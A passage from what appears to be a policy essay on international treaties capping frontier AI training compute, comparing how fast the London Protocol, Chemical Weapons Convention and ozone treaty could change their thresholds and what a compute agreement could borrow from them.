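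$$\text{cap} < \frac{D}{3^t}.$$

If $D$ is $10^{26}$ FLOP and the cap can change in 100 days, as the London Protocol's annex did, the cap can start at about $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If a change takes 27 months, as it did for the nerve agents, the cap would have to start near $8 \times 10^{24}$. If it takes three years, as the faster CFC phase-out did, the cap would have to start at $3.7 \times 10^{24}$, and the treaty would forbid a great deal of training that is harmless today. Even a cap that fell automatically each year would need a fast procedure for surprises.

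Every international change in the table took at least a year from the first evidence. Even if nobody had objected to listing the nerve agents, the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines would have allowed up to 14 months between a proposal and its taking effect. Much of that time is for governments to consult experts and change their own laws. An AI agreement could shorten the wait, for example by letting a change apply provisionally after thirty days and lapse unless the members confirmed it within six months. But a body that could act this quickly would have more power over companies and would make more mistakes.

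### What a compute agreement could borrow

The easiest feature to copy is the separation between the main promise and the numbers. Governments could ratify a treaty that limits frontier training and put the threshold in an annex that they can change by a vote. The voting rule would need care, because a country with few AI companies might readily vote for a cap that wouldn't burden it. One option, modeled on the ozone treaty's separate majorities, is to require a majority of the countries that train frontier models and a majority of the others.

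A compute agreement could also have a standing panel with a duty to report, probably every few months instead of every four years. Laboratories would have to tell the panel about new training methods before publishing them, or its reports would be out of date. Like the ozone panels, it would need experts from industry, but only a few companies train frontier models, and most people who understand the work are employed by one of them or own shares in one. The treaty could require the panel to look for new dangers and also for rules that are too strict, which the WHO's experts were not required to do for cannabis.

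Other parts of the ozone treaty's success would be harder to repeat. Scientists could detect CFC-11 production in China because the gas drifts across borders, and stations in Japan and South Korea could measure it without China's permission. An AI training run does not release a gas that would let foreign stations detect it.

The largest difference between CFCs and AI is probably the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold without CFCs, so customers lost little when producers switched, and DuPont could profit from the change. With AI, the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers want. A model that can redesign a protein to treat a disease may also be able to redesign a virus, and one that finds flaws in software can help people fix or exploit them. Specialised models can replace general ones for some purposes, such as reading X-rays, and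 a hospital that uses one may lose nothing under a cap. Nobody has yet found a safer substitute for AI that automates research itself.
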